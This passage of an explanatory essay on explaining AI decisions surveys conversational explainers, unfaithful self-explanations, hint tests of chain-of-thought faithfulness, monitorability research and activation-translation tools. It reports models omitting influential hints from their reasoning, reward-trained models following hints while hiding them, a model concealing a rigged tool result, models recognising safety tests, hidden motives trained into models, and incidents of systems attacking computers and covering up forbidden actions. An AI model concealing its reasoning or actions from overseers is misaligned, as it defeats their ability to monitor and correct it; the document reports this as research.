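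A better language model would probably do better at this. But while textbooks explain black holes, none explains why a particular network refused the bank's applicant, so a language model that has not examined the network could still only guess.

### From a question to an answer

A conversational explainer deals with this by connecting the conversation to the model that made the decision. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents TalkToModel, an early system of this kind built for models that work on tables of data, such as loan records. Suppose our bank had installed it and the applicant typed, "Would I have got the loan if I owed £400 less?"

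1. A language model translates the question into a short program in a special-purpose language. In this case the program selects the applicant's record, lowers the debt by £400 and asks for a prediction.
2. The system runs the program on the bank's network, which gives a score of 0.082. If the applicant had asked why the bank refused the loan, the system would have had to choose an explanation method as well. TalkToModel runs several, measures how closely each one matches the model, and keeps the most accurate.
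3. The system puts the result into words. The applicant reads that the prediction would change from refusal to approval.
4. The system keeps track of the conversation. If the applicant then asks, "What about £300?", it knows whose debt to change, and the answer this time is a refusal, with a score of 0.074.

The scores come from running the network, so the language model does not need an explanation of why the network behaves as it does. The letter about employment history was not based on running the network.

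Each step can still go wrong. Slack and colleagues tested the translation step on questions that they wrote and crowdworkers rephrased. Their best language model, a version of T5, produced exactly the right program for 63.5% of questions about a credit model and 76.8% of questions about a diabetes model. When a question needed a combination of commands that the language model had not seen in training, the figures fell to 44.6% and 51.2%. The system can force the language model to write a program that will run, but that program may give a precise answer to a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and the user may never notice.

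Choosing the method matters just as much. If a user asks whether earning more would help, a Shapley value can lead to the wrong answer, as it did for the borrower who owed £110,000. To answer that question, the system would have to rerun the network with a higher income.

A correct result can also mislead when the system puts it into words. In a sample conversation from Slack and colleagues, someone asks which patients the diabetes model gets wrong. TalkToModel replies, in part, that the model is incorrect for 100% of a certain group, which has two patients. It gives the group's size, but a hurried reader might miss it.

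Slack and colleagues had healthcare workers and graduate students in machine learning answer questions about the diabetes model, using TalkToModel for half the questions and a point-and-click dashboard for the rest. Of the healthcare workers, 82.2% found TalkToModel easier and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Of the students, 84.6% found it easier, but only 53.8% said they would be more likely to use it, perhaps because they were already comfortable with dashboards. Slack and colleagues also report that participants were more effective with TalkToModel.

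Participants had to look up facts, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. A tool that finds such facts quickly is useful to an auditor. Participants did not have to decide whether the model was right about the patient.

Rerunning a network also can't show where its inputs came from. Our applicant's real problem was a six-week-old debt figure, which a chatbot could discover only with the bank's records. Kalo and Guha (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, built a prototype that gives a language model a record of the data sources and processing steps behind an output to answer from. They have tried it only on simulated users. Language models played six characters, including a "curious citizen" and a "data skeptic", and another language model marked the conversations out of 5. Depending on the character, the chatbot averaged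 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. Those marks are an easy way to compare designs, but they can't show that a person would understand anything better.

### Ten loan applications

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether talking to an explainer helps people make decisions. Its 306 participants played loan officers, which makes it the closest of these studies to our bank. For each of ten applications, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their decision. The AI was a collection of decision trees rather than a deep network, and the researchers chose the applications so that it was right seven times out of ten.

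All five groups saw the prediction. The first got no explanation. The second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see what the AI would predict. The third got the same explanations from a chatbot that they controlled with buttons and menus. The fourth had a similar chatbot, which also compared the explanations with the three facts people had said they based their own decision on. The fifth could type freely to an agent based on the language model GPT-4. The agent chose among the five methods and put the results into words.

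The self-reliance score in the table measures how often people who were right at first stuck to their answer after seeing the AI disagree.

| Group | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Correct decisions | Self-reliance | AI's three mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 62% | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 89% | 67% | 0.23 | 0.4 |
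| Chatbot that compared reasons | 85% | 64% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Language-model agent | 89% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.2 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the two percentages. People with the language-model agent disagreed with the AI on 1.1 applications out of ten and got 0.7 fewer right than the AI. They must therefore have overruled it wrongly 0.9 times on average and rightly only 0.2 times. People without explanations rightly overruled it 0.9 times, but they also wrongly overruled it more often (1.7 times out of the seven applications where its advice was good).

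Most of the fall in self-reliance came with any kind of explanation. Self-reliance dropped from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with the dashboard. The two chatbots with buttons did not differ significantly from the dashboard, but the language-model agent was significantly worse. Some of the extra agreement was helpful, since people who were wrong at first and got the right answer from the AI switched more often with the first chatbot (0.60) than with no explanation (0.35). The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and no group was significantly more accurate than another. Every group would have done better on average by copying the AI. People with the language-model agent spent 62 minutes on the study and got 63% right, compared with 22 minutes and 62% for people without explanations.

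According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface can produce better understanding than the dashboard, but the test of that hypothesis did not support it. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chatbots with buttons. He and colleagues also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three facts people said had most influenced their own decision with the facts that Shapley values ranked highest for the AI. People with the language-model agent did significantly worse on this measure than all the other groups with explanations. The measure is imperfect, because someone could understand that the AI relied on credit history and still prefer to go by income.

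He and colleagues suspect the same illusion of explanatory depth that Chromik and colleagues looked for. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The more strongly people agreed that the explanations had improved their understanding, the less they stuck to their own correct answers (a correlation of −0.29). Another possibility is that the agent worked as a second adviser. Some people asked it whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, and if it repeated the AI's prediction, they may have felt that two experts disagreed with them.

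The result for the language-model agent needs some caution. The researchers added that group after registering their study plan and recruited its participants as a follow-up, so they were not randomly assigned as participants in the other four groups were. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model would write better replies, but I would not assume that greater fluency would solve the problem, because the most fluent explainer in this experiment left people least able to resist bad advice.

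### What people read into an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) worried instead that people read things into an explanation that are not there. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before and had no training in machine learning. Each looked at the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. Alex needed a score of 50 but had received 31 from a small neural network.

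The interviewees saw three explanations, one at a time. The first was a feature attribution made with Shapley values, and the second was a counterfactual. The third was a set of curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one fact about Alex changed and the rest stayed the same. For each explanation, Xuan and colleagues asked which facts had mattered most, whether a particular fact had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could do to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

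People mostly read the explanations correctly when the explanations contained the answer. When the answer was missing, they rarely noticed and made up a rule for getting it. All nine participants judged how important a fact was from the shape of its curve. Seven assumed that the facts in the smallest counterfactual were the most important. Four thought an attribution showed what would happen if the fact changed. One of them reasoned that because three facts had contributed negatively, their values must be low and Alex should raise them.

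These rules are wrong but understandable. Debt made no difference in the comparison with the sister, but our applicant's curve for debt is much steeper than the one for income, so it is natural to conclude that debt caused the unfavorable result.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term from software engineering. An explanation hides the process that produced it, which causes no problem until the reader asks a question whose answer depends on that process. Whether an explanation leaks therefore depends on both the explanation and the question.

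Xuan and colleagues next showed people all three explanations together, which between them answered every question, but people tended to pick a favourite and use it for everything. One person had ranked the facts by their curves, saw that the attribution gave a similar ranking, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. The interviewees then tried a typical conversational explainer, which responds to each question with a suitable explanation. They got the right information but often kept their misconceptions. One still thought that a counterfactual lists the most important facts, even after reading an attribution designed to show importance.

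Research on teaching has similarly found that learners with a misconception often keep it when they hear only the correct account, and do better when a text also states the misconception and explains what is wrong with it. Xuan and colleagues applied this finding in a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It has notes on what each kind of explanation is for, how it is made and what it cannot show. When a user asks a question, a language model (GPT-5.1) identifies what they want to know and checks it against the notes for the explanation on the screen. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot first explains why and then supplies one that can.

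Suppose the applicant sees an attribution of +0.375 for income and asks whether earning more would help. The chatbot would explain that the chart compares the applicant with somebody who has no income and no debt, so it can't show the effect of a pay rise. It would then rerun the network with a higher income and report that £33,000 would have been enough. The question is evidence that the applicant has misunderstood the chart, so the chatbot can monitor the applicant's understanding to some extent without waiting for them to say they are confused.

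### A test without the chatbot

Xuan and colleagues tested this with 316 people. About half worked with attributions and the rest with curves, and each half had three groups. One group saw only the explanation and a short note about it. Another used a chatbot that explained what the explanation couldn't show but offered no alternative. The third used the full Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without a chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

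| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and a better explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Attributions, the six unanswerable ones | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Curves, the six unanswerable ones | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

(The top row does not quite fit the paper's other figures. Its separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions imply totals of about 44% and 72% for the first and last groups, but the gain is nearly the same.)

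The scores in the first column are low, given that somebody who ticked "cannot tell" ten times without reading anything would have got 60%. The chatbots can't have taught people only to tick that box, because people also got better at the four questions that did have an answer. With attributions, their score on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

Part of the gain over the first group may have come from the instructions. Xuan and colleagues told people with a chatbot to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and required them to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant. People without a chatbot were not given these tasks and finished the study in about 10 minutes instead of 16. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. Supplying a better explanation added 14.5 percentage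 points for attributions and 22.7 for curves.

This is a little surprising, because the better explanation was not shown during the test and would not have answered the test questions. Xuan and colleagues think the contrast helped, because someone who has seen a ranking of important facts can more easily tell that a curve isn't one. A chatbot that only points out limits may also annoy people. Among people shown attributions, those who used this chatbot rated the explanation as less detailed than those who had no chatbot, though the explanation was the same.

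The experiment did not include a chatbot that gave the better explanation without stating any limits, so the evidence that this doesn't work comes from the nine interviews. In the full Navigator, GPT-5.1 picked the right tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions, and users still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The test came straight after the practice, so it is unclear how much people would remember a week later.

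### Why one chatbot helped and the other did not

He and colleagues found that chatbots made people worse at rejecting an AI's wrong advice, while Xuan and colleagues found that a chatbot made people better at reading an AI's explanations. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A person could get full marks on the second study's test and still approve every bad loan in the first, because knowing that an attribution can't show the effect of a pay rise doesn't help them judge whether a borrower will repay.

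The chatbots also had different jobs. Those in the loan experiment mostly supplied explanations on request, as did the one that failed in Xuan and colleagues' interviews, so the two studies roughly agree about that design. The Navigator looked for and corrected one kind of mistake, and the test counted mistakes of the same kind. This is a sensible way to find out whether a correction works, but it gives little evidence about mistakes the designers did not anticipate.

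The fourth group's chatbot in the loan experiment did try to correct something, by comparing people's reasons with the AI's. The comparison shows a loan officer that the two disagree, but not which is right. An officer who learns that the AI gives more weight to credit history could reasonably assume that the AI is the better judge and that they should do the same.

To reduce overreliance, a chatbot would probably have to discuss the AI's mistakes. None of the five methods in the loan experiment did this. They all described how the AI reached its prediction or what would change it, which is possible even when the prediction is wrong. TalkToModel had a command for finding patterns in a model's errors, which would let a loan officer ask how often the network had been wrong about people like the applicant. With enough past cases, the answer could give the officer a reason to overrule the network.

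The applicant is at less risk of overreliance, because they don't want to agree with the refusal, and has more to gain from something like the Navigator. But the participants in both experiments were asking about strangers, and they asked partly because they were required to. He and colleagues made people using the button-operated chatbots view two explanations before moving on, and Xuan and colleagues set a minimum number of questions. Mathur and Desai argue that researchers should study explanations inside real conversations, where the user may already be frustrated or may come back days later expecting the system to remember. Someone who has just been refused a loan might ask better questions than a paid volunteer, or might leave after the first reply.

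## Tests of explanations that language models write

A bank could replace its scoring network with a language model that decides each application and then answers questions about its decision. TalkToModel answered questions by rerunning a separate network and putting the result into words. A language model that explains its own decision has no such result to draw on unless someone adds a step that produces one. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) want language models to word explanations for non-experts, but a separate layer of their framework handles whether those explanations match the model.

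An applicant could ask the model for its reasons after the decision. If the bank allows it, the applicant could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Researchers with access to the weights can train a second system to translate the model's activations into text. These texts might look alike, but they come from different processes, and researchers test them differently.

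### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The researchers also traced what the model had computed. They replaced its neurons with sparse features, similar to those that autoencoders find, and tracked how these features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced its answer. They tested tracings of this kind by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changed as the tracing predicted.

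For this sum, the researchers traced two parallel paths. One combined the rough sizes of the numbers and arrived at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found no sign that the model carried a 1.

Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, distinguishes truthfulness, which is agreement with outside facts, from faithfulness and plausibility. The model's account is truthful, because carrying the 1 does give 95, and it is plausible to anyone who learned addition in primary school, but it isn't faithful. A child could still learn to add from it, and it is a good explanation by Esposito's standard, which doesn't require access to the process.

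The explanation would mislead someone who wanted to predict the model's mistakes, because a person who carries digits makes different ones. If the rough path had produced 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by ten.

The model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its method because it learned the two separately. It can describe how people add because its training text contains many such descriptions, but training shaped its own method by rewarding correct predictions. The same could easily happen with loans, since plenty of text explains why banks refuse people. The applicant would be worse off than the child, because a standard reason for refusing loans may not apply to this one.

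This result comes from one arithmetic problem in one model, which is now old. The tracing method also misses parts of the model's computation, and the researchers estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Preferences planted at random

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got a more encouraging result with a different kind of question. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between condos, loans, holidays and so on using randomly drawn weights. For example, one set of weights might make natural light count heavily in a condo's favour and quiet surroundings count slightly against it. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked the models how much each attribute counted.

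The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, such as the fact that most people like quiet. The models' reports were still reasonably accurate. Further training on examples of accurate reports improved their accuracy, including for decisions that the extra training had not covered.

This result is compatible with the addition example, because Plunkett and colleagues asked how much each factor mattered, while Lindsey and colleagues asked for the steps of a calculation. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other. Loan applicants mostly want to know which factors mattered, so the positive result is more relevant to them. But a list of weights can only describe a simple rule, so it can't describe the penalty in the credit network, where a pay rise helps some applicants and hurts others.

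In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of explanations that the researchers could check. The models learned to describe what internal features represent, what altering particular activations would do, and which parts of an input affected an answer. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model has some useful access to its own workings, beyond what an outsider could guess from its behaviour.

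*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) found evidence that models have some access to their own internal states. The researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a model while it was running, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept in about a fifth of trials, which is too often to be luck but too rarely for such reports to be a reliable measure of what is happening inside the model.

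An auditor could test a bank's chatbot using much the same method as Plunkett and colleagues. The auditor would submit several hundred invented applications, estimate from the decisions how much weight the chatbot gives to income and debt, and compare those estimates with what the chatbot reports. A single applicant can't do this, and can't judge the report's accuracy from its wording, because a made-up report is as fluent as an accurate one.

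### The hint test

A chain of thought is more likely than an explanation written after the answer to have helped cause that answer. A language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time, and uses everything written so far as input for the next. If the reasoning contains the figure £24,600, that figure can affect the decision. But the network also does a great deal of computation to produce each token, and none of it has to appear in the text.

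The usual test of whether the reasoning leaves out something important has three steps:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of whether models' explanations mention the cues that influence their answers. In one version, the researchers gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A, which made the models more likely to choose A on new questions. In another, the user suggested an answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models gave reasons unrelated to these cues. The researchers read 426 explanations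 for biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

Those models predate "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two reasoning models, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For the hints a developer would most want to know about, such as an answer the model had apparently obtained without permission, the figures were 20% and 29%.

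Models sometimes change their answers at random, so these figures need correcting. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. When the hint is added, 40 answers change to the hinted option and 10 change to the two remaining options, 5 to each. About 5 of the 40 would therefore probably have changed without the hint, so the hint caused about 35. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 cases, the corrected rate is 10 out of 35, or 29%, instead of 25%. Chen and colleagues corrected their scores along these lines.

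Claude's reasoning averaged over 2,000 tokens when it omitted the hint and about 1,400 when it mentioned it, which suggests that the hint wasn't left out to save space. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow these hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

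*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a case in which a model's written reasoning looked like an independent check of a user's answer but depended on that answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that they had got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate such a cosine on its own. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5, and confirmed the answer of 4. Tracing the model's computation showed that it got 0.8 by working backwards from the 4 in the hint. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

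This matters to anyone who gives a model their opinion along with a question. Suppose a loan officer writes, "I think we should refuse this one, but please check," and gets a page of reasons for refusal that never mentions the remark. The officer can get some evidence of whether the remark affected the answer by deleting it and asking again.

If a model's reasoning mentions a hint, that is evidence that the hint influenced the answer, because models are unlikely to cite an influence that played no part. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the hint had no influence. Suppose a stray remark in the file decides half of all cases, and the reasoning mentions it in 25% of those cases and never in the others. Of every 1,000 cases, there will be 375 in which the remark decides the case but the reasoning doesn't mention it, and 500 in which the remark plays no part. If the reasoning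 doesn't mention the remark, there is still a 43% chance (375 out of 875) that it decided the case, compared with 50% before anyone read the reasoning.

Hint tests probably understate how much chains of thought reveal about a model's reasoning on harder tasks. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without working anything out, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results. *Monitoring Monitorability* tests a wider range of tasks and finds that someone who reads the reasoning catches misbehaviour better than someone who sees only the actions. It calls the leading models generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and finds that longer reasoning usually reveals more. Chen and colleagues' finding about length seems to conflict with this, but they compared different answers from the same model, and some of those may have been long because the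 model was building a roundabout case for the hinted option.

### Why the reasoning may reveal less in future

Developers read chains of thought mostly to catch misbehaviour rather than to explain a decision to an applicant, but both uses depend on the reasoning containing whatever drove the output. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described the chance to read models' reasoning as useful but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their choices would affect it.

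OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, studies two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, because whatever the model can do that way need not appear in the text. The second is controlling the text, for instance by following an instruction to keep something out of it. Better base models, which predict ordinary text more accurately before any further training, do more without written reasoning, and so do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase control over the text, and so can training on other models' text. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

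In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text, and that training after the base stage quickly made them worse at it. This appears to conflict with the November finding that reinforcement learning can make them better at it. The effect may depend on the details of the training.

The evidence about unwritten reasoning is more consistent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects results linking this kind of reasoning to perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick from eight equally likely tokens. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, and models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning. If that continues, ordinary progress will make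 chains of thought less informative even if nobody intends it. draganover also mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is a "looped" transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more work before it writes anything.

Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The measure is mutual information:

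information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If the bank's model approves half of all applicants, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict decisions with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning carries about 0.53 bits. Bakker and Anwar tested this reward on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had taught a model to hide things from a monitor. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem.

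This only partly helps users, because reasoning can let them predict a decision without describing what caused it, as the misleading explanations of the bail model did.

Some chat products show users a summary of the chain of thought, written by another model, instead of the original. This lack of disclosure adds to any existing opacity, and summarizing is another step at which information can be lost.

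### Asking a second model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers plain-English questions about them. It isn't given the text that the other model was processing. Researchers might ask it what language the text is in, or whether the other model has recognised that it is being tested.

To train an oracle, researchers need examples with known answers, which they can create by planting the answers themselves. In one training example, a user asks an assistant to make its next reply a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers take activations from the conversation and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. At the bank, they could instruct a model to mark down students and train the oracle to detect that instruction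 from the activations alone. They can then measure the oracle's accuracy on planted instructions that weren't in its training data.

The oracle's answers are harder to check in a real case, where nobody planted anything. The question itself can suggest an answer. If most of the bank's refusals are due to debt, an oracle that answers "debt" whenever someone asks about a refusal will usually be right without reading the activations. A simple check is to ask the same question about activations from an unrelated file. If the answer stays the same, the oracle isn't basing it on the activations.

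Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and were cautious about the results. Rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. In one test, some oracles ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text before the activation. In another, when asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. The small, narrow set of training questions probably made these problems worse.

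### A description that has to work backwards

Their main method does without the question. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so it minimises

error = squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt activation

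The credit network shows why this helps. The applicant's two activations were 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the average applicant's are 0.5 and 0.3. The second copy might guess 0.15 and 0.1 from the text "both numbers are just above zero", with a squared error of 0.0025. It could do no better than guess the average from the text "the applicant changed jobs last year", with a squared error of 0.13. The letter about employment history would therefore score badly, however convincing it was, because it contains no information about the activations.

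A meaningless text could still score well. If both copies learned that "teapot" stands for the activation values 0.2 and 0.1, the error would be zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such private codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so apparently most of the information used to rebuild them came from the ordinary meaning of the words.

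When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the output was nonsense. They therefore first trained the copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. The translator thus begins by imitating plausible guesses, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases. After this stage, the rebuilt activations captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals. Further training on the reconstruction error raised this to 60% to 80%.

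### Checking the translations

The translations contain many false details. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a man and a carrot, the translations quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. For a passage on Korean history, one translation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General claims about the theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims did not fall during training.

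A reader can check claims of this kind against the original text, but not claims about the model's internal processing, so the researchers tested those indirectly. In the rhyme, the first line ended with "grab it", and the translation suggested that the model was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the translation to describe a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the running model. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

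Another case resembles the sum of 36 and 59. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a tool that runs code, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then gone back to that answer. A separate tracing of its features supported this. The user got the right number, but would naturally have assumed that it came from the tool.

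The translations can also reveal influences that the model's own text leaves out. In an experiment much like a hint test, a user asked for a random odd number while the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the translations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a translation and fed the difference back into the model, odd numbers became much more common. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on the version of the model that Anthropic sells to developers.

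Anthropic has used the method to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test as a test, since good behaviour is less reassuring if it depends on the model recognising the test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translations showed such signs in 16% of cases when Claude was tested for destructive actions while coding, though Claude's own text never mentioned a test. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The signs became rarer, or at least no more common, when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

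These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model recognises a test. The researchers translated only 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response, and on one test they found fewer signs of recognition in the translations than in the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic also set up a game in which an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. With the translations, and without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

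The translator is itself a large network that nobody can fully explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that it could make its own inferences from an activation and describe something that the original model never inferred. They treat the translations as a source of ideas to test by other means. This worked well when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data, where they found English prompts paired with replies in other languages.

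A user could follow the same procedure for several open-weight models, because the researchers released translators for them. The tenants' adviser who suspects a letting agency's model could translate its activations at the applicant's surname, then resubmit the application under a different surname. The adviser would have to choose which activations to translate, because each one yields about 500 tokens of description, and translating a whole 1,000-token application would produce about half a million tokens, many of them wrong in detail. Repeated mentions of the applicant's nationality would be a good reason to test for discrimination, but would not show that nationality had changed the ranking.

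### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

If reading models' written reasoning becomes less reliable, developers will need ways to inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to find out why a model acted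 as it did, and they can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

Lindsey admits that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, partly because of superposition. Translating activations into text has worked better, and some of Anthropic's monitors for its working systems now use tools that do this. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

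Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the change, had seen reverse-engineering succeed when he worked out the five-dial algorithm in the small addition network.

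The new priorities suit developers better than users. A monitor that scans activations for signs of an attack can be useful even if it is often wrong, because staff can investigate each alarm. Someone a bank turns down gets one explanation, usually without the activations or anyone to investigate them. The experiment with false headlines showed that a well-written explanation can persuade people of something untrue.
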